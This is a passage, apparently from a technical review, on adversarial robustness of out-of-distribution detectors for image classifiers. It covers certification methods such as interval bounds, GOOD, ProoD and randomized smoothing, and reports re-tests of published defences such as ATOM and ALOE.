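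The true rates are probably higher. An attacker who only needs some wrong class could try all nine and keep the one most likely to pass the verifier, but the test gave each image only one target. Three versions of the $\ell_\infty$ attack gave nearly the same result, which is mildly reassuring, but all three used one target per image.

The protection also depended on the norm. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, about 95% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers got past the verifier, compared with 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of this difference. On images 32 pixels wide, the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 permits much larger changes than those used to train the verifier. At STL-10's full width of 96 pixels, the corresponding length is 5.2, which is more than the budget allows.

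### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proves that any system that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ with a reject option can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ without one. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an altered image than to classify it correctly, even though detection only requires noticing that something is wrong.

Take an original image $x$ of class $y$ for which the system is robust. It accepts $x$ and gives it class $y$. For every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either returns $y$ or rejects the image. An attacker now submits $\hat x$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The new classifier works as follows:

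1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, return its class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

Step 1 returns $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If step 2 finds an accepted image $x'$, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$, so the class of $x'$ must also be $y$. The search always finds an accepted image, because $x$ itself is accepted and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so step 3 is never needed for $x$. The new classifier is right on every image for which the original system was robust, so its error rate under attack is no higher than the original system's.

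An image with a single pixel shows where the half comes from. Suppose the pixel starts at 120 and the system is robust within 8 levels, from 112 to 128. If the attacker moves the pixel to 124 and the system rejects it, the search covers 4 levels either way, from 120 to 128, and any accepted value there has the right class. If the attacker moves the pixel to 126, the search covers 122 to 130. The system might accept 129 or 130 with a wrong class, because it is robust only up to 128.

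An exhaustive search is impractical for real images. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by at most 4 whole levels, giving nine options per value, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates. A gradient search is faster, but it can miss the accepted images for the same reasons that an attack can miss harmful ones.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a system can reject any image that has a differently classified image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The resulting system is robust with a reject option at $\epsilon$, but it also rejects some unaltered images.

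### What 14 published claims imply

The reduction is still useful for checking published results. If a detector's reported performance implies a classifier much better than any known one, either the detector is an unnoticed breakthrough or its test was too weak.

To compare the detector with a classifier, Tramèr adds three error rates: the share of unaltered images that the detector rejects, the share of attacked images that it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Subtracting the sum from 100% gives the minimum robust accuracy that the paper claims. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this is 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at half the budget.

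He applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best then known. Some examples are:

| Images | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 ($\ell_2$) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 ($\ell_2$) | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, original Mahalanobis detector | 20/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 81% | 59% |
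| ImageNet | 10/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 30% | 55% |

The last two rows are the exceptions. Tramèr describes the other 12 claims as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but three exceed it by only 2 to 7 percentage points. One claim for handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker who can make changes that large could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could detect.

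Most of the 14 papers used fixed attacks that did not target the detector, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Researchers who never meant to claim worst-case robustness could object to this reading, but their figures would then provide little evidence about how a detector performs against an attacker who knows about it. Detectors meant to protect image classifiers have repeatedly failed against attackers who took them into account.

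A more serious objection is that the implied classifier needs an enormous search for each image, so it might really beat any practical classifier. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled this out, but notes that the construction needs no extra training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but fails on new ones.

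Certified results also fit the factor of two. The best certified detector he cites has 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best certified classifier has 39% at 4/255.

The same arithmetic applies to the verifier. On CIFAR-10, its classifier has an error rate of 7.0%, the detector rejects 5.6% of unaltered images, and 57.2% of successful attacks get through. Subtracting these from 100% leaves about 30% at 8/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255 in 2022. The claim is therefore plausible without a breakthrough, but this check can't show that the attacks were strong enough.

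### What the reduction leaves out

Tramèr's definition covers only images that belong to one of the classifier's classes. A mailbox has no correct class for the constructed classifier to return, so the reduction doesn't limit how well a detector can recognise unfamiliar objects, with or without perturbations. A system could be perfectly robust by his definition and still accept every mailbox as a stop sign. The reduction also doesn't apply to a detector that works without a classifier, such as one that inspects parts on a production line.

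This definition of robustness also leaves out false alarms on perturbed images, because it counts every rejection of one as a success. A system that rejected every altered stop sign would be robust by this definition, but anyone able to alter the images slightly could stop it from recognising stop signs.

The proof applies only to measures of distance in which two steps of $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. It doesn't apply to adversarial patches, which researchers usually measure by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't combine into one patch of twice the size. A paper that reports only an AUROC can't be checked in this way, because the calculation uses the rates of false alarms and misses at a single threshold.

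## What can be proved about an anomaly score under attack?

A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, rather than only those tested in an attack. The simplest proofs track the range of possible values through a network, one layer at a time.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a detector computes $s(x)=2x_1-x_2$, so the input (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, $x_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The score is lowest at (0.4, 0.3), where it equals 0.5, and highest at (0.6, 0.1), where it equals 1.1. If the threshold is 0.4, the detector flags this input whichever of these changes the attacker makes. If the attacker can change only $x_1$, the score stays between 0.6 and 1.0.

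An operator sees only the received input, which someone may already have altered. The original must be no farther from the received input than the attack budget allows, so the same calculation gives a range for the original's score.

Interval bound propagation applies this arithmetic to every unit in a network. Let $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ be the lowest and highest possible outputs of each unit in a layer. Split the weight matrix $W$ into its positive entries $W_+$ and its negative entries $W_-$. The bounds for the next layer are

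$$\overline z_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_+\overline z+W_-\underline z+b),\qquad \underline z_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_+\underline z+W_-\overline z+b).$$

A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes one from 0 to 0.3.

The bounds are exact for a single linear layer but usually too wide after that. Take the same input and a network with two hidden units:

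$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.6),\qquad s=h_1-h_2.$$

The score is 0.7. The first unit ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 and the second from 0 to 0.3, so the bounds on the score are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1. The true range is only 0.4 to 1.0. To reach 0.2, the attacker would need $x_1=0.4$ for the first unit and $x_1=0.6$ for the second. Interval bounds record the range of each unit but not which inputs produce it, so they include impossible combinations like this one.

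The interval here is 1.5 times as wide as the true range. If every layer widened it by that factor, it would be about 8 times as wide as the true range after five layers and about 1,500 times as wide after 18. Researchers therefore include the bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

### GOOD: bounding a classifier's confidence

GOOD, the classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained to stay unconfident around anomalies, uses interval bounds on its confidence. Its anomaly score is in effect 1 minus the confidence, so an upper bound on the confidence is a lower bound on the score. The probability of class $k$ depends only on differences between logits:

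$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-(z_k-z_l)}}.$$

The researchers bound the difference between each pair of logits directly, which is tighter than bounding the two logits separately. For example, let $z_1=3h$ and $z_2=2h$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. Separate bounds allow a difference anywhere from −2 to 3, but the actual difference is $h$, which lies between 0 and 1. If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above about 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a version of GOOD trained on CIFAR-10 guarantees that the confidence stays below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 to each pixel value.

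For each training anomaly, the loss includes the term $\ln(1+d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the largest upper bound on any logit difference. These bounds can be very large early in training, and the logarithm keeps them from dominating the classification loss. For example, a bound of 1,000 adds about 13 to the loss instead of 500,000. The researchers also raise the budget and the weight of this term gradually, because training can otherwise fail.

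Guarantees varied widely between tasks. GOOD-100 applies the worst-case loss to all training anomalies in a batch, and GOOD-80 applies it only to the easiest 80%:

| Version | Normal images | Anomalous images | Budget | AUROC, no attack | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| GOOD-100 | Digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
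| GOOD-100 | Digits | Letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The house-number result is close to the ideal, since almost every perturbed photograph provably scores above almost every house number. For letters, the worst case could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538. On CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 improved ordinary detection but weakened the guarantee to below chance.

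GOOD-80 still classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this with 71.2% for an earlier classifier trained with interval bounds to keep its label under changes of 2/255. Certifying a detector against miss attacks probably reduces accuracy less than certifying a classifier, because the detector's output has to be flat only around anomalies. A certified classifier's output has to be nearly flat around normal images too, including those close to another class.

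But the method needs fairly shallow networks, because the intervals widen with depth. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the settings used for CIFAR-10, its classification accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

ProoD avoids this problem by leaving the classifier out of the proof. A small five-layer network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $p(\text{normal}\mid x)$ that an input is normal. A separate classifier of any depth estimates the class on the assumption that it is. With $K$ classes, ProoD combines them as

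$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{normal})\,p(\text{normal}\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(\text{normal}\mid x)\big).$$

An input that the discriminator considers anomalous therefore gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, so

$$p(y\mid x)\le \frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(\text{normal}\mid x).$$

Suppose there are ten classes and interval bounds prove that the discriminator's probability stays at or below 0.2 for every perturbation within the attack budget. The combined confidence then cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain. This proof requires one bound on the discriminator, while GOOD requires bounds on all pairs of logits.

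Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, using ordinary outputs for normal images and interval bounds for anomalous ones. They then freeze it and train the classifier on the combined probabilities. If they trained both together, the discriminator could learn to classify everything as normal, which would remove the cap.

The cap also depends on the constant $\Delta$ described earlier, which multiplies the odds of "normal" by about 20 on CIFAR-10. In the example, it raises the discriminator's probability from 0.20 to 0.83 and the cap from 0.28 to 0.85. This is why the full system has a weaker guarantee than the discriminator alone. With CIFAR-100 images as the anomalies, the discriminator has an AUROC of 0.629 without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.571, while the full system has 0.898 and 0.461.

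The results for ProoD at a budget of 0.01 include:

| Normal images | Anomalous images | AUROC, no attack | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

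For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the two bounds are so close that a stronger attack or a more precise proof could change the result only slightly. A larger change would require a better detector.

ProoD's guarantee of 0.461 is below chance. Its true worst case is also below chance, because an actual attack brought ProoD down to 0.468. ProoD still did far better than the ordinary classifier's 0.007, and it kept a classification accuracy of 95.0%.

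Meinke and colleagues also prove that ProoD has low confidence far from the data. An ordinary ReLU network almost always becomes more confident as an input is scaled up. The last layer of ProoD's discriminator has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs feeding it are never negative. If at least one of these outputs keeps growing as the input is scaled up, the logit for "normal" falls without limit and every class probability approaches $1/K$. This matters little for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but could matter for unbounded inputs.

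### Smoothing a score with random noise

Smoothing scores many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and uses the median score. It needs no access to the network's layers. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed this method for object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture, but its proof works for any numerical output.

Let the noise follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. For an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the median after an attack stays between two percentiles of the noisy scores before the attack:

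$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma).$$

With $\epsilon=\sigma/2$, these are $\Phi(-0.5)=30.9\%$ and $\Phi(0.5)=69.1\%$.

The proof uses a cut-off $t$ and the share $q(x)$ of noisy copies of $x$ that score at most $t$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q(x))$ changes by at most the distance the input moves. If $t$ is the 69.1st percentile of the original input's noisy scores, then $\Phi^{-1}(q)=0.5$. A perturbation of length $\sigma/2$ can lower this value by at most 0.5, to zero, where $q$ is 50%. At least half of the noisy copies of the perturbed input therefore still score at most $t$, so the new median is no higher than $t$. The same argument in the other direction shows that the new median is no lower than the 30.9th percentile of the original's noisy scores.

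Suppose the noisy scores of an anomalous input have a median of 5.0, with the 31st percentile at 4.1 and the 69th at 5.8. No perturbation of length $\sigma/2$ can move the median outside the range from 4.1 to 5.8, so a detector with a threshold of 4 is certain to flag the input. The guarantee weakens quickly as the allowed perturbation grows, because the range widens to the 16th and 84th percentiles at length $\sigma$ and to about the 2nd and 98th at $2\sigma$.

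The mean would be a poor choice because a few extreme scores can move it far. Suppose scores can range from 0 to 1,000 and the mean of the noisy scores is 5. For a budget of $\sigma/2$, the corresponding bounds on the mean are about 1 and 19, however tightly the observed scores cluster. If scores have no upper limit, the mean has no upper bound.

In practice, a tester has to estimate the percentiles from a sample and allow for sampling error. Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies per image and require 99.999% confidence in each bound. For the 69.1st percentile, that would mean using roughly the 1,471st lowest score instead of the 1,383rd. The certificate therefore holds with very high probability rather than with certainty, and it requires 2,000 runs of the detector per image.

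The guarantees can be weak. In their experiments, smoothing lowered average precision, a standard measure of how well the boxes match real objects, from 0.487 to about 0.32, and the certified value at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.36 was only 0.042. An attack reduced the share of objects found by 1.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that the bound is loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have done more damage.

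### The certified version of AdvRAD

Cao and colleagues apply smoothing to AdvRAD, their detector for industrial defects. AdvRAD adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained for that task. The model was trained only on normal products, so its output tends to lack the defect. AdvRAD bases its score on the difference between the image and this output.

The theorem behind the certified version of AdvRAD is flawed as stated. According to the theorem, if a share $p$ of the noisy scores is above a threshold, with $p$ greater than one half, then the *mean* noisy score stays above that threshold for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. But if 60% of the noisy scores are 2 and the rest are 0, the mean is 1.2, which is below a threshold of 1.5 even without a perturbation. Chiang and colleagues proved the claim for the median, which is 2 in this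 example. The published figures are therefore best read as estimates for a version of AdvRAD that uses the median.

Cao and colleagues compute certified AUROC by checking every threshold and counting only the decisions that no perturbation within the budget can change. They report it for four of the 15 MVTec AD categories:

| Category | Noise $\sigma$ | No budget | $\ell_2$ budget 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
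|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Wood | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.792 | 0.667 |

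The zeros do not show that an attack would succeed. They all occur where the budget is 1.6 times the noise, and a certificate at that ratio requires about 94.5% of the noisy scores to fall on the same side of the threshold. A small sample of noisy copies can't establish such a high share even if every score in it falls on the same side, which may explain why all four categories drop to exactly zero.

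Adding more noise extends the certificate but can hide the defect. For bottles, doubling the noise lowered AUROC from 0.999 to 0.665 before any attack. The certificate also covers only very small perturbations for images of this size. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.2 spread evenly over them changes each by about a ninth of a brightness level. A perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length 17 times as large. AdvRAD's results against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore come from experiments rather than proof.

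### ROSS: smoothing without a certificate

A newer detector uses the median of noisy scores without claiming a proof. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present ROSS, which can be added to an existing OOD score without retraining the classifier. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an image and computes their median $m$ and their median absolute deviation $v$, which is the typical distance of a copy's score from the median. With the sign reversed so that higher means more anomalous, the final score is

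$$s=m-\frac{\lambda}{v}\max(0,\,T-m).$$

Here $T$ is the 95th percentile of $m$ on held-out normal images, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. An image that already looks normal gets an even lower score if its noisy scores agree closely, because the scores of familiar images should be more stable under noise than those of unfamiliar ones.

Chiang and colleagues' proof could bound $m$, but ROSS also divides by $v$. If a perturbation can bring $v$ close to zero, the score can fall almost without limit, so a certificate would also need a lower bound on $v$.

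Even the guarantee for the median would be almost useless at the budgets tested. On CIFAR images, a perturbation at the 2/255 limit can have an $\ell_2$ length of 0.43, more than four times the noise of 0.1. The guarantee then depends on percentiles of about 0.0007% and 99.9993%, which 25 noisy copies are too few to estimate.

The measured results are better. Stoica and colleagues averaged AUROC over six collections of anomalous images, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a base score called GEN, computed from the class probabilities:

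| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Miss attack at 4/255 | Miss attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Without ROSS, the miss attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered the AUROC of GEN to 0.035. ROSS did about as well against false-alarm attacks as against miss attacks, reaching an AUROC of 0.569 at the same budget with noise of 0.1.

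These figures probably overstate the robustness of ROSS. The main attack follows the gradient of the base score for 40 steps and ignores both the median and $v$. In a smaller test, the researchers attacked ROSS itself, averaging gradients over the noise, and AUROC was about 3 percentage points higher than under the main attack. They conclude that attacking the base score is the stronger test. But an attack on the final score should be able to do at least as well, so this one may have done worse only because it needed more noisy copies or better settings. They also describe ROSS as gradient-free. It does compute its score without gradients, but an attacker can still use them, because the median of 25 scores is the score of one noisy copy, which the attacker can differentiate.

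### Detectors with a bounded rate of change

A detector can also be built so that its score never changes faster than its input. A function is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|s(x')-s(x)|\le\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

for every pair of inputs. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 can then raise or lower the score by at most 0.2. No noise or repeated scoring is necessary, and the guarantee covers both misses and false alarms. To compute a guaranteed AUROC against miss attacks, a tester simply subtracts 0.2 from every anomalous score.

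The linear score at the start of this section is not 1-Lipschitz, because its steepest slope is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=2.24$. Dividing the score by 2.24 makes it 1-Lipschitz. The length of the PCA residual is already 1-Lipschitz, so the attacker in the earlier example had to remove part of the anomaly itself.

For a deep network, the designer can limit each weight matrix so that it never lengthens a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart either, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. The distance from its output to a fixed centre is also 1-Lipschitz, which allows a certified detector in the style of Deep SVDD.

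It is easier to prevent a network from stretching differences between inputs than to make it preserve the differences that matter. If each layer shrinks the difference between a scratched part and a sound one by 10%, only 35% of it remains after ten layers. The two parts then get similar scores, and even a small guaranteed limit on how far an attacker can shift a score can exceed the gap between them. Multiplying the score by a constant doesn't help, because the limit grows by the same factor.

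The guarantee is also weak against changes spread across many pixels. For example, the score could shift by up to 1.74 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR image.

### Limits of the guarantees

GOOD and ProoD guarantee robustness only against miss attacks. ProoD's formula limits only how high the confidence can go, so an attacker can still alter a normal image until the uncertified classifier's confidence drops and the detector raises a false alarm. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out protection against such attacks because robustness around normal images tends to reduce classification accuracy. Both methods also depend on suitable training anomalies. Each certificate is valid for the image it covers, but a high average on one collection of anomalies does not guarantee a high average on another.

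A guaranteed AUROC may also say nothing about a detector's performance at a fixed threshold. If the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs, every missed anomaly scores no higher than those 5%. A miss rate of $r$ therefore reduces AUROC by at least $0.05r$, apart from ties, so

$$r\le\frac{1-\text{guaranteed AUROC}}{0.05}.$$

This limit is below 100% only if the guaranteed AUROC exceeds 0.95. None of the ProoD results above comes close to that, which is consistent with the earlier observation that ProoD has no useful bounds on its miss rate. The formula does give a useful bound on easier tasks, such as distinguishing photographs from house numbers, where GOOD's guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 means that at most 38% of the perturbed photographs can escape detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

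## Which claims of robust detection have held up under stronger attacks?

Few detectors with published claims of robustness have faced attacks designed by other researchers, and for most newer defences the figures come from their developers. ATOM, a defence against miss attacks, lost nearly all its reported robustness in such a test, even though the perturbation budget was smaller than the one it was trained for. ALOE, whose developers had mainly claimed robustness to tiny perturbations, failed against larger ones. One trained version of a third defence, ACET, held up well under a small budget, as did an ordinary classifier trained adversarially.

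### What ATOM's developers reported

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection via Informative Outlier Mining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ATOM, a classifier with an extra class for anomalies. Its anomaly score is the probability of that class. During training, PGD perturbs half of the example anomalies to make them look normal, and the network learns to put them in the extra class anyway.

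ATOM also selects its example anomalies, because most web images are so unlike the normal inputs that the network soon recognises them easily and learns little more from them. Before each round of training, ATOM draws 400,000 images from a large web collection, sorts them by anomaly score and trains on 100,000 of them. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it skips the 50,000 images with the lowest scores, because some show the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, and takes the next 100,000.

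Adversarial training provided most of the robustness in the developers' own tests. Under a miss attack, AUROC was 0.012 with image selection alone, 0.686 with adversarial training on randomly chosen images, and 0.889 with both.

For comparison, they also reported results for ACET, an earlier method that trains a classifier to keep its confidence low on perturbed anomalies. Two versions of the paper give different figures for the same kind of test, a miss attack averaged over six collections of anomalous images:

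| Normal images | ATOM, earlier version | ATOM, final version | ACET, earlier version | ACET, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.889 | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.506 | 0.595 |

Meinke and colleagues describe these as claims of near-perfect detection at a budget of 8/255, but only the earlier ATOM result on CIFAR-10 comes close to that level. Even in the final version, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images missed 21% of the perturbed anomalies on CIFAR-10 and 39% on CIFAR-100.

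### The released models under a smaller budget

Meinke and colleagues attacked the models that ATOM's developers had released. The developers had trained them to withstand changes of 8/255, and the new attack allowed only 0.01, about a third as much. It used the suite described earlier, with its varied starting points, and perturbed only the anomalous images. AUROC under attack was:

| Anomalous images | ATOM, CIFAR-10 | ACET, CIFAR-10 | ATOM, CIFAR-100 | ACET, CIFAR-100 |
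|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR collection | 0.144 | 0.805 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| House numbers | 0.086 | 0.876 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Classrooms | 0.400 | 0.950 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| Smooth noise | 0.188 | 0.983 | 0.150 | 0.003 |

Three of the four models had almost no robustness left, and their worst case at 8/255 can't be any better.

The two papers used mostly different anomalies, but this does not fully explain the gap, because their results also conflict on house numbers, which both used. The CIFAR-10 model's published average over six results was 0.889, so each result must be at least 0.34, even if the other five are perfect. The re-test found 0.086 on house numbers. For the CIFAR-100 model, the minimum is 0.28 and the re-test found 0.002. If the released models are the ones behind the published averages, the original attack must have missed many harmful perturbations.

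The fourth model, ACET on CIFAR-10, is an exception. Its 0.805 against CIFAR-100 is close to the average that ATOM's developers had reported for ACET. The re-test doesn't contradict their figure, but it can't confirm it because they had allowed larger changes. Making the model robust lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images to 91.5%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary classifier.

The result may not carry over to other ACET models. When Meinke and colleagues trained ACET with a different network and different example anomalies, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 at the same budget was only 0.040. They found that training ACET or ATOM gave inconsistent results and sometimes produced almost no robustness, so a claim about either method needs to specify the trained model.

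The suite that broke ATOM can also miss weaknesses. It lowered the released version of GOOD-80 to 0.639 against CIFAR-100, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had already reported 0.482 for GOOD-80 on the same task and budget. Each group attacked about 1,000 images, so sampling error is unlikely to account for the gap of 0.157. Unlike the newer suite, the one Bitterwolf and colleagues used started some attacks from images that had fooled other detectors. ACET's 0.805 could be too high for the same reason.

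### How easy anomalies raise an average

The choice of anomalies can still change the overall result considerably. Meinke and colleagues tested their own retrained CIFAR-10 models on additional collections, again at 0.01:

| Anomalous images | ATOM | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.220 | 0.034 |
| House numbers | 0.241 | 0.046 |
| Textures | 0.747 | 0.416 |
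| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.984 | 0.913 |
| iSUN scenes | 0.988 | 0.921 |

ATOM's developers had used these six collections. The retrained ATOM averages 0.55 over them, but only 0.35 over the four collections in the main re-test. The result is 0.121 on cropped pictures from one scene collection and 0.984 on resized pictures from the same collection. This may be because shrinking a whole photograph to 32 pixels leaves traces that the network can recognise even after an attack. If so, the high results on resized scenes are weak evidence that the detector would notice an unfamiliar object.

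### Three faults in earlier tests

Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested a wider range of detectors with perturbations of up to 8/255. They criticised earlier tests for attacking the wrong target, using small perturbations, and perturbing only the normal inputs or only the anomalous ones.

The first criticism applies to OSAD, whose developers attacked the classifier but not the detector's score. The second applies to ALOE, which its developers tested mainly at 1/255. The third applies to ATOM and ACET, whose tests left the normal images unperturbed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also criticise how some of these defences are trained. OSAD trains without anomalies, and the others train on a limited sample of them.

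The paper's own attack targeted the final score and perturbed the normal images, the anomalous images or both. The results below use CIFAR-10 as the normal data and are averaged over eight collections of anomalies. The scoring rule is in brackets.

| Detector | No attack | False-alarm attack | Miss attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (Mahalanobis) | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
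| OSAD (OpenMax) | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE (maximum softmax) | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT (OpenMax) | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The vision transformer, a large image network with no defence, had the best result before the attack and the worst after it. HAT is a form of adversarial training for classifiers, designed to lose less accuracy than the usual kind. Although it is trained without anomalies, it did better under the two-sided attack than OSAD and ALOE, which were designed for OOD detection.

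The researchers describe almost all earlier defences as "worse than random", which fits the results for two-sided attacks best. When the attack changes only one side, OSAD, ALOE and HAT all stay slightly above 0.5 with the scoring rules shown.

For ATOM and ACET, the third criticism concerns the scope of the claim. Their developers never claimed to stop false-alarm attacks. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed only the normal images, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.983 to 0.156. This result matters to an operator who fears false alarms, but it doesn't refute a claim about misses. The same group's miss attack on ATOM, which gave an AUROC of 0.447, is a fairer test of that claim.

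### Did ALOE's claim fail?

ALOE perturbs both normal and anomalous images during training. Chen and colleagues, who also developed ATOM, attacked both kinds of image when they tested ALOE. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 1/255, ALOE had an AUROC of 0.913 under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding ODIN, a method that rescales the classifier's confidence, raised this to 0.927. The best earlier method scored 0.343, which gives the paper's headline improvement of 58.4 percentage points.

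They also reported results at larger budgets, still with ten steps and both sides attacked:

| Budget | ALOE's AUROC | Share of anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.913 | 54% |
| 2/255 | 0.833 | 76% |
| 3/255 | 0.735 | 83% |
| 4/255 | 0.755 | 83% |

The miss rates use a threshold that accepts 95% of the perturbed normal images. At that threshold, ALOE missed more than half of the anomalies even at 1/255. The number of PGD steps in training depended on the budget, which suggests that each row comes from a separately trained model. This could explain why AUROC rises slightly between 3/255 and 4/255, which would be impossible for the worst case of a single model.

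Azizmalayeri and colleagues also report attacking both normal and anomalous inputs with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. Their result was 0.373, about half the original 0.755. The original test used the same budget and number of steps, so a longer attack can't explain the difference.

The re-test used a different model and a wider set of anomalies. Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.983 before any attack for the version of ALOE they trained at 1/255. The re-test used a version trained at 8/255, which scored 0.843 before any attack, and such heavy training may have weakened ordinary detection. The re-test also included handwritten digits, birds and flowers as anomalies, which the original test did not. The failure at 8/255 shows that ALOE does not withstand large perturbations, but the re-test did not try the original model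 at 1/255, so the claim at that budget has not been tested against stronger attacks.

### How ATD works and where it is weak

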